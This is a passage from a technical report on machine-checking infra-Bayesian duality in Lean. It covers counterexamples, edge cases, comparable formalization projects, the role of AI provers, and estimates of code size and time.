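The theorem would be false without the hypothesis `sa`. Let X be a single point, so that a pair is two numbers (λ, b) and its value at t is λt + b. Let H be the set of pairs whose value is at least 0 at t = 1/2 and at least 1 at t = 1. H contains arbitrarily steep lines through the point (1/2, 0), so for t < 1/2 the values at t have no lower bound. Mathlib defines the infimum of such a set of real numbers as 0 rather than −∞, so `expect H` is 0 up to t = 1/2 and 2t − 1 after that. This function is uniformly continuous, and it is 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, but it is not concave because its graph bends upwards at 1/2. H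 satisfies every condition except `sa`, which fails because H contains the pair (2, −1), whose value at t = 0 is −1.

The bounded version of the theorem adds a Lipschitz constant to `IsInfraFun` and a bound on ℓ(1) at minimal points to `IsInfraSet`. Its proof should use the repaired argument for the mass bound. One corollary then introduces measures, stating that if X is also Hausdorff, every minimal point is (m, b) for exactly one regular finite measure m.

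### From finite spaces to compact ones

A separate proof of the duality for finite X would soon become redundant, because Mathlib's separation theorems already cover the general case. Such a proof could also hide a gap like the one in the published mass bound, which disappears when X is finite. The finite case is more useful for testing definitions that someone has written for compact X from the start. A sensible order of work is:

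1. Define functionals on C(X,[0,1]), with and without normalization, and prove that pushforward, mixture and updating preserve their properties.
2. Test these operations on finite spaces, where every value is a minimum of a few fractions.
3. Define the cone S. Prove that it is closed, that its bounded parts are compact, and that closed subsets have minimal points.
4. Prove the general correspondence between nonempty, closed, convex, upper-complete sets and concave, upper semicontinuous functionals.
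5. Add monotonicity, uniform continuity, normalization and the Lipschitz bound as separate results.
6. Apply the Riesz theorem to the minimal points, and derive the correspondence for credal sets as a corollary.

Steps 1 and 2 don't depend on the duality, so they can be useful even if the rest takes a long time. Step 4 comes before step 5 because the general correspondence doesn't use monotonicity, and keeping the conditions separate shows which ones each later result needs.

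Several small calculations are suitable for step 2. Before the observation, the running example has the functional

h(x, y, z) = min(0.5x + 0.3y + 0.2z, 0.2x + 0.2y + 0.6z).

Updating on the first two outcomes, with the third worth 0.5, should give min(5x/6 + y/2, (x + y + 1)/3). A single probability distribution should update by Bayes' rule whatever value the excluded outcomes are given.

Another test checks the order of operations in a product. The product of h₁ and h₂ applies h₂ to f(x, y) as a function of y, then applies h₁ to the result as a function of x. Let x be a fair coin, let y be a bit about which nothing is known, and let f be 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If h₁ is the belief about the coin, the adversary sees the coin before choosing y and can always avoid a match, so the product's value is 0. In the other order, the adversary chooses y without seeing the coin, so y matches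 half the time and the value is 1/2.

A two-state process tests repeated steps. From state A, the next state is B with a probability between 2/3 and 1, and from B it is A with a probability in the same range. Starting at A, the probability of being in B should lie in [2/3, 1] after one step, [0, 5/9] after two and [8/27, 1] after three. The length of the part of [0, 1] outside the interval is multiplied by 2/3 at each further step.

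These tests cannot check continuity, because every function on a finite space is continuous. Continuity matters once beliefs depend on a state, because the pushforward through a family of beliefs K(x) sends f to h(x ↦ K(x)(f)), and h is defined only on continuous functions. On an infinite compact space, K(x)(f) must therefore depend continuously on x for each f, and all the functionals K(x) must share the same δ for each ε in the definition of uniform continuity. The space 1, 2, 3, …, ∞ is a good test case because it is the simplest infinite compact space and the counterexample to the published mass bound is already defined on it.

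### Edge cases

If X is empty, there is exactly one function from X to [0,1], so the constant functions 0 and 1 are equal. No functional h can then satisfy both h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, which means there are no infradistributions over X. The Lean theorem doesn't need to assume that X is nonempty, because both sides of its equivalence are false when X is empty. Any construction that assumes an infradistribution exists must also assume that X is nonempty.

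The other versions behave differently on the empty space. The only measure there is zero, so a pair is just a number b. An inframeasure is determined by its smallest b, which can be any non-negative number. If mass plus b must be at most 1, the possible beliefs are the numbers in [0,1]. There are no probability distributions on the empty space, so there are no credal sets. There is one homogeneous ultracontribution, the set containing only the zero measure.

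These cases matter for infra-Bayesian logic, which has a type with no elements. If a belief over the empty space has the value a, its pushforward to any other space is the constant functional a. That functional is a legitimate belief in the version that requires mass plus b to be at most 1, but it cannot be normalized.

An update fails when the divisor in its formula is zero, but Lean evaluates the quotient as 0. The updated functional is then 0 everywhere, including at the constant function 1, so it is not an infradistribution. A safe design defines the unnormalized update for every inframeasure and requires a proof that h(0) < h(1) to normalize it.

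Lean's convention for division by zero causes no error in the update of a mixture of hypotheses. Each hypothesis contributes its weight times its divisor times its updated value. By monotonicity, the difference in the numerator lies between 0 and the divisor, so if the divisor is zero, the true contribution is also zero, which is what Lean computes. The formula for updating a mixture therefore requires only that the sum of the weighted divisors be positive.

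After an update, Kosoy and Appel move the belief to a smaller space, which in Lean would change the belief's type after every observation. Keeping the belief on X avoids this. The complete plan Lf + (1 − L)g depends on f only where L, the probability of the observation, is positive, so the values of f elsewhere don't affect the updated functional.

Kosoy's introduction to imprecise probability defines a credal set as a closed convex set, while Kosoy and Pathak also require it to be nonempty. A formal version needs this requirement because of Lean's convention for the infimum of an empty set. The half-space beliefs in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* are always nonempty, since their constant c is at most 1 and a guaranteed reward of 1 therefore meets the constraint. Kosoy and Pathak instead restrict the hypothesis class to hypotheses whose linear equations have a solution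 in the ball for every arm.

Ideally, "and" would be continuous in infra-Bayesian logic, but it is interpreted as intersection, which is not continuous. On [0,1], let Θₙ contain the multiples of the point mass at 1/n by numbers from 0 to 1, and let Θ contain the same multiples of the point mass at 0. Θₙ converges to Θ in Hausdorff distance, but the intersection of Θₙ and Θ contains only the zero measure for every n, whereas the intersection of Θ with itself is Θ. No working semantics is known for the higher-order form of the logic, in which predicates can apply to other predicates. The first-order form on finite sets avoids the problem, so anyone formalizing the logic should start there.

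## Has any of this been machine-checked, and how large is the job?

Nobody appears to have machine-checked any part of infra-Bayesianism. The closest formal results concern beliefs over finitely many outcomes, and one of them proves half of the duality for credal sets. With the AI tools of late 2026, one experienced person could probably formalize the duality on compact spaces in one to three months, using about 3,000 to 6,000 lines of Lean.

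A search on 5 December 2026 found no formalization of infra-Bayesianism. It covered arXiv and a general web index, which includes pages from the alignment forums and from the archive of Zulip, the chat service where Lean users discuss their work. The search terms were infra-Bayesianism, infradistribution, a-measure, credal set and lower prevision, combined with Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The search did not go through the contents of GitHub or the Archive of Formal Proofs, so it could have missed a small or unannounced project.

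People have rechecked some of the proofs by hand. For example, *proof section to an introduction to credal sets and infra* redoes the proof of a 2020 proposition in more detail. But that proof is written in ordinary prose, as is the original duality proof, which the topic page *Infra-Bayesianism* lists as a 46-minute read.

### Formal theories of imprecise belief

The Rocq work closest to this subject concerns belief functions, which assign mass to sets of outcomes. Mass on the set {a, c} represents evidence that the outcome is a or c, without favouring either. The worst-case value of f is the sum, over all sets A, of the mass on A times the lowest value of f on A. Troffaes's coin, whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7, has mass 0.28 on heads, 0.3 on tails and 0.42 on the set {heads, tails}.

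*Bel-Games* (Pomeret-Coquot, Fargier and Martin-Dorel, 2023) formalizes belief functions with finite support and uses them to extend Bayesian games, in which players have private information. It gives three proofs that such an extended game can be converted into a game of complete information, so that existing algorithms apply. A later version, the Rocq package *coq-belgames* (2023), covers several theories of uncertainty, including imprecise probabilities, and is based on capacities, which assign a number to each event.

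Capacities can't represent every credal set. In the running example before the observation, the credal set is the segment from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Its lowest probabilities for events are the same as those of a belief function with mass 0.2 on each single outcome, 0.3 on {a, c} and 0.1 on {b, c}. The gamble pays 0.6 on a, nothing on b and 0.5 on c, so the belief function values it at

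0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.37,

whereas its worst case over the credal set is 0.40. Both methods value the sure payment at 0.38. An agent that kept only the lowest probabilities of events would therefore choose the sure payment, and an agent that kept the whole credal set would gamble.

A Lean theorem about financial risk is closer to the duality. Coelho (2026), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing, Formalized in Lean 4*, considers a function ρ that assigns a number to each loss L on a finite set of states. ρ is a coherent risk measure if larger losses never have lower risk, adding a constant to L adds the same constant to ρ(L), multiplying L by a positive number multiplies ρ(L) by the same number, and ρ(L + L′) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(L′). The same conditions define a sublinear expectation in Peng's theory. If f is a utility function, h(f) = −ρ(−f) is the functional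 of a crisp infradistribution.

Coelho proved that ρ(L) is the least upper bound of the expected loss over a set of probability distributions. The proof starts with the acceptable losses, those with ρ(L) ≤ 0, which form a closed convex cone. If ρ(L) > b, then L − b is outside the cone, so a hyperplane separates the two. After scaling, the hyperplane's coefficients form a probability distribution q. Under q, every acceptable loss has expected value at most 0, and L has expected value above b. Since b can be as close to ρ(L) as we like, these distributions are enough to recover ρ.

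The theorem shows that going from a functional to a set and back recovers the original functional, for finite X and with every number b equal to 0. It does not include the converse result, that a closed convex set of distributions can be recovered from its functional.

A formal proof of the finite case can be very short. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) describes a Lean module of about 200 lines that contains Stiemke's lemma, which is a separation theorem, and a pricing theorem derived from it. By the lemma, a subspace of a finite-dimensional space contains no nonzero vector with all entries non-negative exactly when some vector with all entries positive is orthogonal to the subspace.

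Some Lean theorems prove less than their names suggest. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) formalizes results about attitudes to ambiguity, but its versions of two classical representation theorems take the hardest construction as an explicit hypothesis instead of carrying it out. An infra-Bayesian project could similarly assume, for instance, the representation of the whole dual of C(X) without proving it.

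### What comparable projects required

The largest comparable project is a proof of de Finetti's theorem. An infinite random sequence is exchangeable if reordering finitely many of its terms doesn't change its distribution. The theorem is that every such sequence is a mixture of sequences of independent, identically distributed terms. For example, one can generate an exchangeable sequence of coin flips by choosing a bias at random and then flipping a coin with that bias forever. *Three Roads to de Finetti's Theorem in Lean 4* (Freer, 2026) gives three separate proofs, two of them restricted to real-valued sequences whose terms have finite variance.

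Freer's formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem took just under three months, with extensive use of Claude and GPT models. It has about 43,500 lines, 113 files and 667 theorems and lemmas, according to a Zulip post (Freer 2026, *formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem*). The three proofs take up 12, 24 and 15 files (Reservoir, *Exchangeability*), so roughly half of the files contain shared definitions and general probability theory. One of the proofs required Freer to develop the convergence of reverse martingales, and another required machinery for applying the mean ergodic theorem.

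Choosing definitions can be harder than proving theorems about them. Marion (2025), in *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*, proved that rules for choosing each step of a random process from its past determine a distribution over infinite histories. On paper, one can write the chain of rules as a formula ending in three dots. In Lean, (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z) are different types, so even stating that chaining is associative requires explicit conversions. Marion avoided most of these conversions by describing every stage as a map from histories up to time a to distributions over histories up to time b, where each map copies the part of the history already known. Maps from a to b and from b to c then compose directly. The same difficulty will arise in a formal theory of infra-Bayesian agents, which must chain beliefs about successive observations.

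Degenne had to change a basic definition partway through. The theory of Markov kernels first defined an operation that gives the joint distribution of two successive random steps, then used it to derive the distribution of the second step. The joint operation requires a finiteness condition that the distribution of the second step does not need, so the derived definition was less general than necessary, and Degenne replaced it with a direct one. The development of kernels takes about 10,000 lines, including the disintegration theorem, which splits a joint distribution into the distribution of one variable and the conditional distribution of the other.

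Hirata's thesis has more in common with the present task because the published theory was incomplete. The thesis builds on quasi-Borel spaces, which are used to define the meaning of probabilistic programs that take functions as inputs. One central construction had no detailed published proof, and its definition differed between papers, so Hirata had to reconstruct the details. The thesis draws on eight entries in Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, dated 2022 to 2025, two of them written with colleagues.

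| Project | Main result | Size | People and time | Additions to the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freer | De Finetti's theorem, three proofs | 43,500 lines | One author, under three months, with AI | Reverse martingales, ergodic machinery |
| Marion | Ionescu-Tulcea theorem | Not stated | One author, time not stated | Chains of Markov kernels |
| Degenne | Markov kernels and disintegration | 10,000 lines | One main author, time not stated | General theory of kernels |
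| Hirata | Prokhorov, Riesz and quasi-Borel spaces | Eight Archive entries | One main author, 2022–2025 | Standard Borel spaces, weak convergence of finite measures |

Marion could use Degenne's kernels and the extension theorem for measures that Degenne and Peter Pfaffelhuber had formalized. Mathlib supports the duality theorem similarly well, and a proof can avoid the main gap in the library.

### What AI provers have changed

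The three AI provers solved the Monge–Kantorovich problem in June 2026, and its mathematics is much like that of the duality. The proof outlined on Lean's problem page minimizes the total cost, a lower semicontinuous function, over a compact set of transport plans. The proof that an infradistribution has minimal points is the same kind of argument, but with a continuous function. If someone writes the definitions, current provers can probably prove this result without much help.

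Results on a larger set of problems are more mixed. *Formal-AVS* is a benchmark of 60 Lean theorems about confidence sequences, which are statistical error bounds that stay valid however long one collects data. General-purpose models given a single attempt solved at most 22. Aristotle, one of the three provers that solved the Monge–Kantorovich problem, solved 53. It also showed that three statements all the other solvers had accepted were false as written.

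A prover's ability to find false statements matters here because the gap in the published proof comes from one, the claim that the affine function of every minimal point touches the graph of h. A good prover might return a counterexample on the space 1, 2, 3, …, ∞. A weaker one would fail without giving a counterexample, and the user wouldn't know whether the claim was false or the prover was too weak to prove it.

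AI tools have also helped to write whole libraries. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* contains 354 theorems in 21,522 lines, produced by an AI-driven search under human guidance. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) describes using AI tools to formalize a probability textbook. In the process, one of the book's theorems turned out to need a hypothesis that the book didn't state.

We can't tell from these projects how much time AI saves, because no one formalized the same theorem with and without it, and few people reported how long the older projects took. Freer's project is still good evidence that the volume of proof is no longer the main constraint, since it produced 43,500 lines in three months.

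### What people still have to do

Human experts still have to check that formal statements match the intended ones, as *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) points out. Coelho's *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) describes a library of about 158,000 lines and 804 catalogued results, with automatic checks that reject any unproved step or additional axiom. The library still contained a convergence theorem whose hypothesis could never hold. The theorem was therefore true but applied to nothing, and only a review of the statements caught the problem.

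A formalization of the duality theorem could easily use a definition that no functional satisfies. Suppose a formalizer declares h on all of C(X), with values in [0,1], and requires it to be concave everywhere. A concave function that is bounded below on an entire line is constant, so h(0) = h(1), which contradicts the normalization h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Lean would then accept a proof of any claim about all such functionals, however absurd. A simple safeguard is to prove that a specific functional satisfies the definition, such as f ↦ f(x) for a fixed point x. Here the attempt would fail immediately, because f(x) can be any real number for f in C(X).

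Reviewers also need a short list of statements to read. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) warns newcomers not to trust an AI-written proof just because it compiles. The recommended layout puts the theorem statements in a separate directory, and two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, check the proofs against them. Coelho restated the risk theorem using only Mathlib's definitions, proved that some example satisfies its hypothesis, and used Comparator to confirm that the library proves exactly that statement. For the duality, the file of statements could be little longer than the Lean code in the previous section, plus the proof that the code's sets match the published ones.

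Getting a machine-checked result into Mathlib takes further work. Its maintainers want definitions that serve many users, so a contributor may have to generalize the results, adopt existing interfaces and break the work into pieces small enough to review. When announcing the de Finetti project, Freer still planned to move parts of it into Mathlib and thought the code could make better use of what Mathlib already had. Degenne describes similar work on measures of the difference between distributions. Mathlib had accepted one definition and a few of its properties, but the rest was not yet in Mathlib.

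General tools, such as the integral representation of the whole dual of C(X), would suit Mathlib. Infradistributions have few users and may fit better in a separate repository. They could also go in the AI-maintained archive of formalized mathematics that *Lean Pool* (2026) describes.

### How large is the job?

Three rough comparisons give similar sizes for the duality on compact spaces:

- **Pages.** Hirata's 2,100 lines for nine pages of Rudin come to about 230 lines a page. The repaired proof and the basic operations on beliefs would fill perhaps 12 to 20 textbook pages, which suggests 2,800 to 4,700 lines.
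- **Lemmas.** Freer's project and *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* both average 60 to 65 lines per theorem. If the duality needs 50 to 90 lemmas, it will take 3,000 to 6,000 lines.
- **Main results.** Coelho's library averages about 200 lines per catalogued result, including supporting material. With 15 to 30 results of that kind, the total is again 3,000 to 6,000 lines.

The page, lemma and result counts are guesses, so the agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Length also depends on style, and AI-written proofs are often longer than they need to be.

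The estimate of one to three months assumes that the formalizer

- knows Lean and functional analysis well, works full time and uses AI provers,
- defines beliefs as functionals and pairs without measures, as the previous section recommends,
- uses the repaired proof of the mass bound, and
- publishes the result outside Mathlib.

It includes the finite tests, the bounded case, and a proof that the formal definition agrees with the published one. At Freer's rate, writing 6,000 lines would take less than two weeks. The rest of the time is for trying out definitions, finding mistakes in statements and having someone who knows the theory review them. A poor early choice, like the one Degenne had to reverse, could use up most of the allowance.

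| Scope | Lines of Lean | Time for one person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finite X, with updating and mixtures | 500–1,000 | 1–2 weeks |
| Duality on compact spaces | 3,000–6,000 | 1–3 months |
| Hausdorff and KR distances, compactness of the space of beliefs | 1,500–3,000 more | 2–6 weeks more |
| Duality on Polish spaces | 3,000–8,000 more | 1–4 months more |

The last row is the least certain because it depends on Nendel's theorem about the strict topology, and no formal version of that theorem is known. Anyone working in Isabelle would also have to develop a theory of locally convex spaces before starting on the duality. Getting the work accepted into Mathlib would probably take several more months of review and rewriting. AI provers shorten that part least because it depends on the time of a few human reviewers.
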